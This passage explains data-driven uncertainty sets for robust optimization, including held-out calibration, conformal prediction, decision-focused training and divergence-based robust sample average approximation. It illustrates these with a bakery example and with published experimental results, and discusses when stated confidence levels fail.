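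The amount of data limits how complex that shape can be. An ellipsoid with a full covariance matrix can follow correlations, but if the first part of the sample has fewer observations than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Hong and colleagues then ignore the correlations and use only the variance of each component. In one of their tests, the data had 1,100 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay along 11 directions. With 120 observations, the simplified ellipsoid gave an average objective value of −1039 in a minimization problem. Reducing the data to those 11 directions before fitting a full ellipsoid improved this to −1189.

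In another test, the data came from five separate clusters. A single ellipsoid gave an objective value of −846 (lower is better), a union of equal balls around the individual data points gave −1034, and one ellipsoid per cluster gave −1091. None of these sets missed the 5% target in 1,000 repetitions, so the last two shapes improved the objective while still meeting the safety requirement.

### Reshaping the set around a first decision

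Even a shape that follows the data closely takes no account of which outcomes would do harm, and that depends on the decision.

Let x\* be the best decision that satisfies the chance constraint, and consider the set of all outcomes that x\* can handle, { u : f(u, x\*) ≤ 0 }. This set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − ε, because x\* satisfies the chance constraint. And x\* is safe throughout the set by definition, so robust optimization over it can find a decision as good as x\*. Nobody knows x\* in advance, but Hong and colleagues replace it with an approximation:

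1. Fit an ellipsoid to the first part of the data, just large enough to contain 95% of those observations, and solve the robust problem. This gives a first decision x₀.
2. Replace the old t with t(u) = f(u, x₀), the amount by which x₀ breaks the constraint when the outcome is u.
3. Apply the rank rule to the held-out data to find s, and solve the robust problem again over the set { u : f(u, x₀) ≤ s }.

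The guarantee still holds because the rank rule only requires the analyst to fix t before using the held-out data. The new t meets this condition because the first decision x₀ depends only on the first part of the data. The guarantee holds even if x₀ itself is unsafe. If x₀ breaks the constraint too often, s will probably be positive, and the final decision will have to be more cautious and may have a worse objective value than x₀. If s is zero or negative, x₀ is safe throughout the new set, so the final decision is at least as good as x₀.

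For the ten-product oven, f(u, x₀) is total demand minus a constant, so the analyst ranks the held-out days by total demand. With 60 such days, the required capacity is typically about 1,144 items. A ball around the average demands, sized on the same 60 days, would typically require about 1,300. If the analyst knew the distribution, the smallest safe capacity would be 1,104.

The step is equally simple for a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b with random coefficients a and a fixed positive b. The new set contains every a with aᵀx₀ ≤ b + s, which is everything on one side of a plane. Any decision that points in a different direction from x₀ would break the constraint somewhere in this unbounded set. The optimizer can therefore only rescale x₀, and it does so until the decision is as risky as the held-out data allow. If b is also random, rescaling no longer works and the step brings no strict improvement.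 When b is positive, Hong and colleagues suggest dividing the constraint by b so that the right side is a fixed 1.

### What the experiments found

Hong and colleagues tested the method on a linear problem of this kind with ten decision variables. They generated the random coefficients from 15 independent bounded disturbances and drew 120 observations, using 60 to choose the uncertainty set's shape and 60 to set its size. They set α and ε to 5% and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with new data. The objective is a cost, so lower values are better.

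| Method | Average objective | Average violation probability | Runs that missed the 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from Hoeffding's inequality | −748.32 | not given | 0% |
| Ellipsoid sized on held-out data | −785.13 | 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% |
| Set reshaped around a first decision | −943.27 | 0.0163 | 4.4% |
| Scenario sampling | −1006.99 | 0.0822 | 91.6% |

The plain ellipsoid was far too cautious. Its decisions broke the constraint about once in 63,000 cases, when once in 20 was acceptable. It still did better than the Hoeffding bound, even though the bound used the correct structure of the disturbances and the ellipsoid was built only from the data.

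Reshaping used much more of the permitted risk. For a rescaled decision, the constraint fails exactly when the outcome falls outside the set, so the Beta distribution predicts both the average violation probability and the share of runs that miss the target. With 60 held-out observations, these should be 1/61 (1.64%) and 4.6%. The measured figures were 1.63% and 4.4%.

Scenario sampling reached the lowest cost by breaking the constraint too often. It needs more than 300 observations for ten variables, so the 120 used here were well below the minimum. At this sample size, the method's standard bound, which *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) states in terms of a Beta distribution, allows a failure rate of up to 92%. The experiment shows how the method performs with too little data and is not evidence against using it with enough.

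The published version has a similar ten-variable test with different disturbances. Hong and colleagues report −988.78 for the ellipsoid and −1087.85 after reshaping. Scenario sampling reached −1114.57 but missed the target in 72.3% of runs. They also include FAST, a variant of scenario sampling for small samples, which finds a tentative decision from 61 observations, then moves it towards one that is safe for every possible outcome until the other 59 observations satisfy the constraint. FAST reached −1071.77 and missed the target in 6.3% of runs, which is within the simulation error of 5%.

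A second group of tests in the preprint used normally distributed coefficients, for which the best possible value is known.

| Decision variables | Observations | Ellipsoid | Reshaped set | Scenario sampling | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 120 | −1189.30 | −1194.83 | missed target in 96.2% of runs | −1196.7 |
| 50 | 120 | −1151.68 | −1176.38 | missed target in all runs | −1193.6 |
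| 100 | 120 | −832.44 | −1112.91 | no finite solution | −1195.3 |
| 100 | 2,331 | −1168.39 | −1194.75 | −1194.14 | −1195.3 |

With 120 observations, the ellipsoid met its 5% target at every dimension, but its objective fell further behind the best possible value as the dimension rose. Part of the drop at 100 variables came from using a simpler ellipsoid without correlations, because 60 observations could not support a fuller one. When there were enough data for scenario sampling, it beat the plain ellipsoid and nearly matched the reshaped set. Hong and colleagues caution that the size of these gaps depends on how the problem is scaled, so the order of the methods is more informative than the differences between them.

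Good assumptions can still give better results than a small sample. In another test with 11 normally distributed coefficients, Hong and colleagues used a conventional bound with the exact mean and covariance and reached −1190.5, close to the optimum of −1193.6. When they used 120 observations instead, an ellipsoid without correlations reached −924.8, and reshaping improved that to −1118.3.

The results are also mixed when several constraints must hold together. In that case t is the largest of the individual violations, each divided by a scale so that a constraint with large numbers doesn't dominate. Hong and colleagues used 336 observations to test a problem with 11 variables and 15 constraints. With normally distributed coefficients, the reshaped set reached −8,030. Scenario sampling did better, at −9,131, as did a conventional bound, at −8,928, which used the known mean and covariance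 and split ε equally among the constraints. When the coefficients came from bounded disturbances, the reshaped set was best at −1,911, just ahead of scenario sampling at −1,882, while the conventional bound reached only −361.

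## Can a smaller set do the same work?

So far the bakery's set has been the same every morning, but the baker usually knows something about the day ahead. Suppose demand averages 90 loaves on weekdays and 125 at weekends, with a standard deviation of 12 on both. Over the whole week, the mean is still 100 and the standard deviation is about 20. If the baker ignores the calendar, keeping the chance of running out at 5% takes about 136 loaves every day. Using the calendar, the baker can make 110 on weekdays and 145 at weekends, an average of 120, with the same chance of running out.

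*Robust Optimization Using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets* (Tulabandhula and Rudin, 2014) gives the example of an ice cream parlour in Boston, which would waste money if its winter plans allowed for record summer sales. A contextual uncertainty set changes with the context, meaning what the decision-maker knows beforehand, such as the weekday or the weather. One of the paper's methods estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for each context and uses the range between them as the set. Several models may fit the same records about equally well, so another method keeps all the models with a low enough error and combines their predictions, with a margin around each.

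### Conformal prediction

Tulabandhula and Rudin take their guarantees from statistical learning theory, so they have to restrict how complex the forecasting model can be. Conformal prediction needs no such restriction. In its simplest form it has four steps, where c is the context and ε the acceptable chance that the set misses the outcome:

1. Fit a forecasting model on one part of the records, and write m(c) for its forecast in context c.
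2. Give each of n held-out days a score that is larger the worse the forecast was. For the baker, who only minds running out, the score can be u − m(c), demand minus forecast.
3. Sort the scores and let s be the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. On a new day with context c, use the set of all demands u for which u − m(c) ≤ s.

The proof assumes that the held-out days and the new day are exchangeable, as i.i.d. days are, meaning that every order of the n + 1 days is equally probable. The new day's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If s has rank r, the new score is at most s with probability r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − ε by the choice of r. Poor forecasts make the scores, and therefore the set, larger, but they don't affect this argument.

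With 100 held-out days and ε = 5%, conformal prediction uses rank 96, so four days stay outside the set. The order-statistic rule for held-out data left out only one, because it also limited the sampling failure probability α. Conformal prediction gives a single probability, averaged over samples and new days, and about 44% of samples of this size produce a set with less than 95% coverage. For the one-product bakery without a calendar, the typical stock is 134 loaves with conformal prediction and 143 with the order-statistic rule. The extra nine loaves protect against an unlucky sample. An analyst who wants that protection can keep the forecasts and scores and use the higher rank.

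Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, construct ellipsoids for several uncertain quantities using full conformal prediction, which doesn't split the data. The method adds a candidate outcome to the records, scores every point in the enlarged sample, and rejects the candidate if its score is among the largest. This is a hypothesis test of whether the candidate belongs with the other points, and the set contains every candidate the test does not reject. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of the measure t(u) that Hong and colleagues use for ellipsoids. The sets are valid for any sample size, though conservative.

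A conformal ellipsoid is used in a robust problem just like any other ellipsoid. The forecast m(c) replaces the fixed centre, the scores determine the radius, and the solver solves a new problem whenever the context changes.

Different scores produce sets of different shapes. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) lists work on ellipsoids, general convex sets and nonconvex sets, as well as methods that select the best of a finite collection of conformal sets. The ranking argument no longer applies, however, if an analyst simply sizes twenty sets on the same held-out days and keeps the smallest.

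### On average, or in each context

The baker who made 136 loaves every day met the 5% target overall, but ran out on about 18% of weekend days and almost never on weekdays. The conformal guarantee permits this because it also averages over contexts.

Forecasting the mean doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 loaves on weekdays and 20 at weekends. With a single allowance of 20 loaves above the forecast, the bakery runs out on 5% of days overall, but on 0.6% of weekdays and 16% of weekend days. Dividing each score by a forecast of the standard deviation would correct this if that forecast is accurate, and the bakery would stock about 103 loaves on weekdays and 158 at weekends.

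With only two kinds of day, the baker can also rank the days of each kind separately. At ε = 5%, each group needs at least 19 held-out days for a conformal set, or 59 if α is also 5%. Collecting 59 weekend days takes about 30 weeks. But if the context is ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 groups, and collecting 59 days for each would take more than 160 years.

A context such as temperature has no groups, because hardly any two days have exactly the same temperature. No finite record can rule out that demand behaves strangely at one particular value, so a useful guarantee for each context requires assuming that similar contexts have similar outcomes. In *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, Wang, Van Parys and Stellato (2026) prove such a guarantee for a method that uses the k past cases with the nearest contexts. They assume that contexts near the new one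 are common enough and that the expected loss changes smoothly with the context.

The bound then depends on k cases instead of the whole sample, and includes a further allowance for the differences between neighbours. Both make the result more conservative. For a fixed k, halving the distance to the neighbours takes 32 times as much data when the context has five variables and about 1,000 times as much when it has ten.

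According to Wang and colleagues, Yeh and others (2025) calibrate their sets by conformal prediction and prove coverage on average over contexts. Chenreddy and Delage (2024) train their sets to reach a target coverage in each context, but check this only in experiments.

### Training the shape for the decision

A conformal set has to contain the outcome, but some decisions don't need that. In the ten-product oven example, a ball that contained the day's demands only 1.2% of the time was enough for safety. Wang and colleagues drop the coverage requirement and train the set on the quality of the decisions it leads to.

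Their set is an ellipsoid whose centre and shape depend on the context, through either linear formulas or a small neural network. Let θ stand for all the numbers in those formulas. For a given θ and context, solving the robust problem gives a decision and a cost ceiling t, which the decision's cost does not exceed anywhere in the set. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average, over past cases, of

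γ × (actual cost) + t,

subject to

CVaR_ε(largest violation) ≤ 0.

The weight γ determines how much average cost matters relative to the ceiling t. The largest violation is the maximum over all the constraints, including the requirement that the actual cost stay below t. Because CVaR is never smaller than Value at Risk, the condition ensures that all the constraints hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. The modeller doesn't have to divide ε among them in advance.

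The training algorithm solves the robust problem for a batch of past cases, calculates how each solution would change if θ changed slightly, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. It increases the penalty on violations when they do not fall fast enough. The training problem is not convex, so the algorithm may miss the best set. It may also stop at a set that exceeds the limit on violations if no small change to θ would reduce them.

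Retraining the set doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues prove this for the case where the outcome follows a bell curve in each context, a single linear cost is uncertain, γ is zero and the guarantee is for each context. The ellipsoid with the true mean and covariance is then already the best of its kind, so retraining it can't allow better decisions without weakening the guarantee.

The situation changes when several constraints share the permitted risk. Wang and colleagues consider two independent quantities that must both stay within their limits with probability 90%. Raising the limit by one standard deviation costs 1 for the first quantity and 4 for the second. An ellipsoid with the usual statistical proportions gives each quantity a margin of 1.63 standard deviations. The lowest-cost margins that meet the 90% requirement are 2.13 for the first and 1.37 for the second, which reduce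 the total cost of the margins by about 6.6%. A suitably stretched ellipsoid produces these margins.

Training on the data complicates the guarantee, because the chosen θ may suit the sample better than it suits new cases. Wang and colleagues therefore prove a result for every θ at once. If the CVaR measured on the sample is below zero by a sufficient margin, the constraints hold with probability at least 1 − ε, and this is true for all such θ together with probability at least 1 − α. The proof lays a fine grid over the possible values of θ, applies Hoeffding's inequality at each grid point and adds up the failure probabilities. This gives

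α = 2(1 + 16Lw/τ)^(q+1) · exp(−Nτ²/2),

where q is the number of parameters in θ, w limits their size, L limits how fast the loss changes with them, and τ is the estimation error that the margin allows for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of the grid grows exponentially with q. For ten stocks and five context variables, the linear formulas have 660 parameters. If Lw is 1 and τ is 0.1, the sample must exceed about 670,000 cases before the bound on α falls below 1. Wang and colleagues train on 300 or 600 cases and acknowledge that the guarantee is "only qualitative" at that size.

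In practice they adjust the radius on separate validation data until about 10% of cases fail. This estimates the violation probability but doesn't allow for an unlucky validation sample. Someone who tested a finished rule on 200 fresh cases could claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 10% only if 12 or fewer cases failed, although 10% of 200 is 20.

### Gains in portfolios and inventories

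Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. In the portfolio problem, an investor divides money among 30 stocks in five sectors, with a limit on the loss from each stock and each sector. The context describes conditions in the sectors and the market. In the inventory problem, a manager distributes a fixed stock among ten shops before demand is known, and demand is occasionally extreme. The training sample had 600 cases for the portfolio problem and 300 for the inventory problem, and the target was a failure rate of at most 10%. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The trained set and the set fitted to the data both use linear formulas in these results.

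| Ellipsoid | Portfolio: cases that failed | Average return | Average loss in worst tenth | Inventory: cases that failed | Average profit | Average profit in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every context | 10.4% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 170 | 164 |
| Fitted to the data in each context | 10.3% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 9.4% | 418 | 183 |
| True mean and covariance in each context | 10.0% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 457 | 207 |
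| Trained for the decision | 10.7% | 11.5% | 6.1% | 9.7% | 431 | 251 |

(The returns and profits leave out cases that broke a constraint other than the cost ceiling.)

Most of the improvement in average results comes from using the context at all. Training for the decision then raises the average portfolio return by a further 23%. In the inventory problem, it adds only 3% to the average profit but 37% to the profit in the worst tenth of cases. Profit in the worst tenth rose from 207 to 250 even when Wang and colleagues started training from the true mean and covariance, so the gain is not just a correction of estimation errors.

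In a smaller portfolio test, with ten stocks and 300 training cases, the trained set had an average return of 9.0%, against 7.3% for the fitted one. But 12.3% of its cases failed, compared with 11.4% for the fitted set, so both missed the target and the trained set was riskier. The trained set also took longer to produce, with about 2.6 hours of training and tuning for each repetition of the 30-stock test, against 37 minutes for the fitted set.

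Another option is to train a single forecast for the decision and use no set. In a two-product newsvendor problem, where a vendor orders stock before knowing demand, this gave the lowest average cost. But the actual cost exceeded the predicted cost in 38% of cases, and in 27% even when training penalized bad outcomes. Without a set, the vendor could not lower that rate by enlarging a radius.

### Robust Sample Average Approximation

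Often the aim is a low average cost, with no constraint that must hold on most days. The guarantee then needs an α but no ε, as with the bakery's flour contract.

The simplest method, sample average approximation, picks the decision with the lowest average cost over the recorded days. That average is too optimistic, because the decision is fitted to chance features of those days. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, recall that the expected value of the lowest sample average is no higher than the lowest true average cost.

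Distributionally robust optimization protects against this by considering a whole set of distributions 𝓕 and choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case average cost:

minimize over x the largest value of E_P[cost(x, ũ)] for P in 𝓕.

*Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) uses the confidence region of a goodness-of-fit test as 𝓕. Such a test checks whether the sample could plausibly have come from one fully specified distribution. The analyst chooses the test and its level α before seeing the data, then solves the problem above with this 𝓕. The set contains the true distribution P\* with probability at least 1 − α, for any sample size if the test's threshold is exact. When it does, the worst-case average cost of the chosen decision is at least its true average cost.

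One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares cumulative curves, which give the share of outcomes below each level. It rejects a distribution whose curve is too far from the sample's at any point. For continuous outcomes, the rejection threshold doesn't depend on the true distribution, so it can be found by simulation.

If demand has no upper limit, this test alone gives an infinite worst-case cost for most cost functions because, like the investor's test of an average, it doesn't restrict the tail. Bertsimas and colleagues add a second test that limits the average of a function that grows at least as fast as the cost. If the two tests have levels α₁ and α₂, the probability that at least one fails is at most α₁ + α₂.

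An alternative is to choose the decision using half the data and estimate its cost using the other half. Bertsimas and colleagues object that the decision uses only half the information, and that the usual bound on its cost, from Student's t-test, can fail badly for ordinary distributions.

### Why one degree of freedom can be enough

A region that has to contain the whole distribution can be much larger than a bound on cost requires. Suppose there are k = 10 possible outcomes, with observed shares p̂₁ to p̂₁₀ in N observations. A close relative of Pearson's test keeps the candidate distribution p if

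N Σ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)² / p̂ⱼ ≤ Γ.

These distributions form a divergence ball around the observed shares, where a divergence measures how much two distributions differ. For the ball to contain P\* with probability 95% in large samples, Γ must be 16.92, the chi-squared threshold with k − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. The ten shares sum to 1, so only nine can vary freely.

For a fixed decision, though, only the errors that change its average cost matter. Let ℓⱼ be its cost in outcome j, and write pⱼ = p̂ⱼ(1 + hⱼ), so that hⱼ is the relative change in the weight of outcome j. The changes must average to zero under the observed shares, and the ball limits the average of their squares to Γ/N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most expensive change makes hⱼ proportional to the amount by which ℓⱼ exceeds the average cost. This gives

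worst average cost = ℓ̄ + √Γ · s/√N,

where ℓ̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost in the sample. (The formula is exact as long as the change doesn't make any probability negative.)

The second term is √Γ standard errors. With Γ = 16.92, that is 4.11 standard errors, but a 95% confidence interval for an average uses only 1.96, which corresponds to Γ = 3.84, the chi-squared threshold with one degree of freedom. If 100 days of records have an average cost of $70 and a standard deviation of $40, the larger ball gives an upper bound of about $86 and the smaller one $78. The baker would need 4.4 times as many days of records to get the same margin from the larger ball. If only the upper bound matters, Γ can be reduced to 2.71. Duchi and colleagues prove that the formula holds in the limit of large samples for many other divergences, and for outcomes that don't come from a finite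 list.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) compares the two thresholds in a newsvendor problem with a fixed order of 30 units. Lam drew 30 observations of demand, calculated the range of average costs across the distributions in a likelihood-based divergence ball, and repeated this 1,000 times. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the range contained the true average cost in 99.6% of repetitions for five possible demands and in essentially all of them for ten or more. With one degree of freedom, it contained the true average cost in 94.1% to 95.4% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%.

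The smaller ball rarely contains the true distribution. With ten outcomes and a large sample, it does so about 8% of the time. If demand is continuous, it never does, because every distribution in the ball gives probability only to the observed values. The bound still works because the formula above reproduces the ordinary confidence bound for an average. As Lam points out, the usual argument that the set probably contains P\* can't explain why the bound works here.

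The calculation applies to a decision fixed in advance. If a region contains P\*, the bound holds for every decision at once. With Γ = 3.84, however, the bound can fail for different decisions in different samples, and an optimizer may pick one for which it fails. Lam raises the threshold just enough to cover all decisions together, setting it at the level that the largest of their squared standardized errors exceeds with probability α. This level depends on how closely the errors of different decisions are related.

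Duchi and colleagues instead cover the optimal value, the lowest average cost that any decision could achieve under P\*. One degree of freedom is then enough if only one decision achieves that value. As the sample grows, the near-optimal decisions all lie close to that one, so only the sampling error of a single average remains. If several decisions tie, the coverage is hard to calculate. This guarantee is also weaker than the one in Robust Sample Average Approximation, which bounds the true cost of the chosen decision. That cost can't be lower than the optimal value and is usually somewhat higher.

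### Coverage in small samples

The threshold of 3.84 gives 95% coverage only in the limit of large samples. Duchi and colleagues measured how often their intervals, which targeted 95% coverage, contained the optimal value in simulated problems. The last column is for a problem that minimizes the CVaR of heavy-tailed losses, where rare, very large values strongly affect the result.

| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with several products | CVaR with heavy tails |
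|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2% | 30.1% | 29.0% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 53.1% |
| 10,000 | 96.4% | 94.7% | 66.9% |
| 100,000 | not tested | not tested | 94.2% |

In the newsvendor problem with 20 observations, an ordinary normal interval contained the optimal value 91.4% of the time, although it uses the same 1.96 standard errors as the robust method. The normal method first finds the decision with the lowest sample average and then adds the margin. The robust method minimizes the average and the margin together, so it favours decisions whose costs happened to vary little in the sample. Its upper bound is therefore never higher than the normal one, and in a small sample it is often too low.

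Heavy tails are a second difficulty, because the ball can reweight the recorded losses but can't include a larger one. The upper bound therefore stays too low until the sample contains enough of the rare large losses that determine the CVaR. Lam's newsvendor example avoided both difficulties with only 30 observations because the order was fixed in advance and demand could not exceed 50.

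## When does the stated confidence fail?

In small samples, the intervals of Duchi and colleagues contained the true value much less often than the stated 95%, because their threshold is correct only in the limit of large samples. Several tests used to build uncertainty sets have thresholds of this kind. The stated confidence also depends on assumptions about the data, and some of these, when false, do more harm as the sample grows.

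### Thresholds for large samples

Some tests are valid at any sample size. The order-statistic rule is one, because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is another if the data are continuous and the threshold is exact, and so is Student's t-test if the data are normally distributed. The chi-squared threshold for Pearson's test and all bootstrapped thresholds are approximations, so sets built with them have a confidence of only approximately 1 − α, although Bertsimas and colleagues state a finite-sample guarantee for their sets.

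The stated confidence can be far off for rare events. Suppose a machine part fails with probability 2%, and the workshop accepts only a 1% risk that its reserve won't cover the repair, so it needs the full $1,000. It has records of 100 parts and uses the variant of Pearson's test that divides by the observed shares. If none of the 100 parts failed, this test rejects every failure rate above zero, so the uncertainty set contains only zero. This happens in 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of samples, so the set misses the true rate more often than the nominal 5%. With the same records, Pearson's test keeps failure rates up to 3.7%, which include the true rate.

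An exact binomial test removes the approximation and, in this simple case, widens the set only slightly. For the earlier record of 10 failures in 100, it keeps failure rates from 4.9% to 17.6% instead of 5.5% to 17.4%. At ε = 20%, that raises the top of the set from 0.87 to 0.88.

Provable thresholds are far larger than bootstrapped ones when the test concerns the mean of several quantities. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two limits on the distance between the true mean and the sample mean. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini derived one from a general inequality, and the other is bootstrapped. The example has two quantities, each with a standard deviation of about 1, and α is 10%.

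| Observations | Threshold from the inequality | Bootstrapped threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | none available | 0.38 |
| 100 | 3.81 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

With 100 observations, the provable threshold allows for an error of nearly four standard deviations in the mean, which makes the set almost useless. A similar formula by Delage and Ye gives no threshold even with 50,000 observations. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore recommend the bootstrap, citing wide experience with samples as small as 100. That experience suggests the bootstrap approximation usually works, but it doesn't limit the approximation's error in a particular problem.

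Picking an allowance by hand has the same weakness. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated the level that a new observation exceeds 10% of the time by adding an allowance of r/√N to that level in the sample. They wanted the estimate to be at least as high as the true level in 95% of samples. For uniformly distributed data, r = 1 was enough, but for a bell curve, only r = 4 was enough, and that was the largest value they tried. The estimate converges to the true level for any r, so convergence doesn't show that the stated confidence is right.

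### Failures rarer than the record

The order-statistic rule is exact, but at ε = 0.1% and α = 5% it needs at least 2,995 held-out days, or about ten years of baking. If a baker with 300 days uses the highest demand on record anyway, the resulting set meets the 0.1% target in only 26% of samples. Those 300 days are just enough for ε = 1%, which requires 299.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of observations grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and that other sampling methods share this drawback. Scenario sampling with 100 decision variables would need 116,989 observations at ε = 0.1%.

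The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. A bell curve fitted to a few weeks of records gives an answer for any ε, but those records lack the observations that would reveal a wrong shape. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, but follows a rescaled Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. Under the bell curve, demand should exceed 133 loaves on 5% of days. It actually does so on 4.4% of days, so a check at this level would find nothing wrong. Demand should exceed 162 loaves on only 0.1% of days, but it does so on 0.5%, five times the target.

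### Repeated looks at the held-out data

The proof for held-out data covers one set, whose shape the analyst fixed beforehand. Suppose the baker instead designs 20 stocking rules and accepts any rule that would have prevented shortages on all 59 held-out days. A rule with a true shortage rate just above 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If all 20 rules are that bad and their shortages occur independently, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

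If the baker writes down the 20 rules in advance, testing each one at α/20 is enough to preserve the stated confidence, by the union bound. This takes 117 held-out days instead of 59. For 1,000 rules, it takes only 194.

Rules are harder to count when each result influences the next rule. Suppose the baker learns after every test only whether the new rule did better or worse than the one before, and adjusts it accordingly. Ten rounds can then lead to any of 1,023 rules. The union bound has to cover all of them, including the ones the baker never tried, so ten rounds require 194 days of data and twenty require 329. An analyst who studies full scores and individual bad days learns much more per round than a yes or no, and soon can't usefully count the rules that might have resulted.

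Calibrating on a fresh sample at the end makes counting unnecessary. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* trains the shape of its set for the decision, then recalibrates the finished set on independent data, which preserves the coverage guarantee. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) builds a set of distributions from conformal sets at several levels. Its theorem requires the analyst to fix the weights of those levels without using the final calibration sample. Both methods need a batch of data reserved for the final calibration.

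Bertsimas and colleagues warn that the same bias arises when an analyst solves the problem with several sets and keeps the one with the best objective value. That value is also a poor guide to performance. Their portfolio test with ten assets measured the return that a portfolio falls below 10% of the time. The method with the best objective value for this return actually averaged −0.54% over 100 repetitions, while the set with the worst objective value averaged −0.40%.

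They recommend building all the candidate sets on one half of the data and comparing the resulting decisions on the other half. The independence of the halves does not guarantee that the chosen set is valid with probability at least 1 − α, although they claim it does. The first half determines which candidates are too small, and a set that is too small tends to give a decision with a better objective value, so comparing objective values on the second half can still favour it. With K candidates, the union bound guarantees a probability of only 1 − Kα. The analyst can fix this by choosing the type of set on one half, then building a set of that type from the other half alone.

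### Dependent days and a different future

The binomial count treats every day as an independent draw. In an extreme case, demand changes from week to week but is the same on all seven days of a week, so a record of 63 days contains only nine draws. The highest of them has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of lying below the level that demand exceeds on 5% of days, compared with 4% for 63 independent days. Dependence is usually weaker than this, but it still reduces the effective sample size. If demand in different weeks is independent, the baker can use one day from each week, but collecting 59 such days takes more than a year.

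Even if days are independent, the stated confidence can fail when the future differs from the past. Suppose a competitor closes and average demand rises from 100 to 110. A baker who knew the old distribution and made 133 loaves now runs out on 12.6% of days. A baker who sized the set on 100 held-out days typically makes 143 loaves and runs out on about 5% of days, while one who used 1,000 held-out days typically makes 135 and runs out on about 10%. The larger sample gives a tighter set, which protects less against a change that neither sample contains.

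Long and colleagues measured the loss of coverage for an image classifier. Each conformal set was a list of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated the sets on 1,000 clean images, then tested them on images with added noise. Coverage was 87% at the mildest of five noise levels and 50% at the strongest.

The known remedies require a limit on how much the distribution can change. One limit uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "Demand is in the set" is an event, so if the distance is at most ρ, coverage falls by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this both on average and with high confidence over the calibration sample. If ρ is 2%, the baker can size the set for ε = 3% and still meet the 5% target. The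 baker then needs at least 99 held-out days instead of 59, and with 100 days the typical stock rises from 143 loaves to 149. If ρ is 5% or more, no set sized this way can guarantee the target.

The shift of ten loaves is modest, but its total variation distance is about 20%, so this remedy fails completely. Limiting how far each outcome can move works much better here. If every outcome moves by at most η, the baker only has to add η to the stock, so ten more loaves restore the original protection. A limit on movement suits a general drift, while total variation suits rare surprises, such as a coach party on one day in 50.

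Long and colleagues combine the two allowances. On mildly blurred images, a version that guarantees coverage only on average averaged 90.7% coverage with a median of 2.5 labels per set, but only 74.5% of calibration samples gave sets with at least 90% coverage. A version that also limits the chance of a calibration sample giving too little coverage reached at least 90% in every trial, with a median of 6.8 labels. On clean images, ordinary conformal sets contained 1.8 labels on average.

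The researchers needed corrupted images to choose allowances that brought the first version to 90% at the mildest level of corruption. The second version kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels and lost it at stronger ones. Clean calibration data can't show which level to expect, so the limit has to come from prior knowledge or from data gathered after the change.

### A wrong model

So far, the baker's record has included requests made after the shelves were empty. Suppose the baker instead records only sales, makes 110 loaves every day, and treats sales as demand. True demand follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, but sales never exceed 110, so their mean is 96.0. The table shows how this affects the 95% interval from Student's t-test.

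| Days of records | Typical interval for average demand | Chance that it contains the true mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89.9 to 102.2 | about 80% |
| 100 | 93.1 to 99.0 | about 23% |
| 400 | 94.6 to 97.5 | under 0.1% |

When the model is wrong, more data narrow the interval around the wrong number. Statisticians call this number the pseudo-true parameter. It is the value that brings the model's distribution closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum-likelihood estimates from a wrong model converge to it under general conditions. For sales at this bakery, the best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 96.0 and a standard deviation of 14.9. A baker who uses this curve to decide how many loaves to make, aiming to run out on 5% of days, makes about 121 and runs out on 15% of days.

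A wrong model can still have the right centre. For the heavy-tailed t-distribution above, the best-fitting bell curve has the correct mean and variance. The usual test of a mean still works well, and Bertsimas and colleagues rely on this robustness in one of their constructions, but they caution that not every test designed for bell curves has it. The standard test of a variance lacks it. With these tails, the sample variance varies twice as much as the test assumes, so a test with a nominal level of 5% rejects the true variance in about 33% of large samples. Standard errors that don't rely on the bell curve correct this but widen the interval. They can't correct the sales record, because they would only give an accurate interval for 96.

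The baker could discover the error in the sales record because sales are exactly 110 on 31% of days, and no bell curve has such a spike. Other errors can't be detected from the record alone. If an assistant forgets to write down one request in 25, recorded demand still looks like a bell curve, but its mean is 96 instead of the true 100. To discover this, the baker would need a second source, such as a few days when someone else counts every customer.

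### When the decision changes the distribution

Searching for the cheapest decision doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a valid uncertainty set covers all decisions at once. But this assumes that the future outcome comes from the same distribution P\* whichever decision the baker makes.

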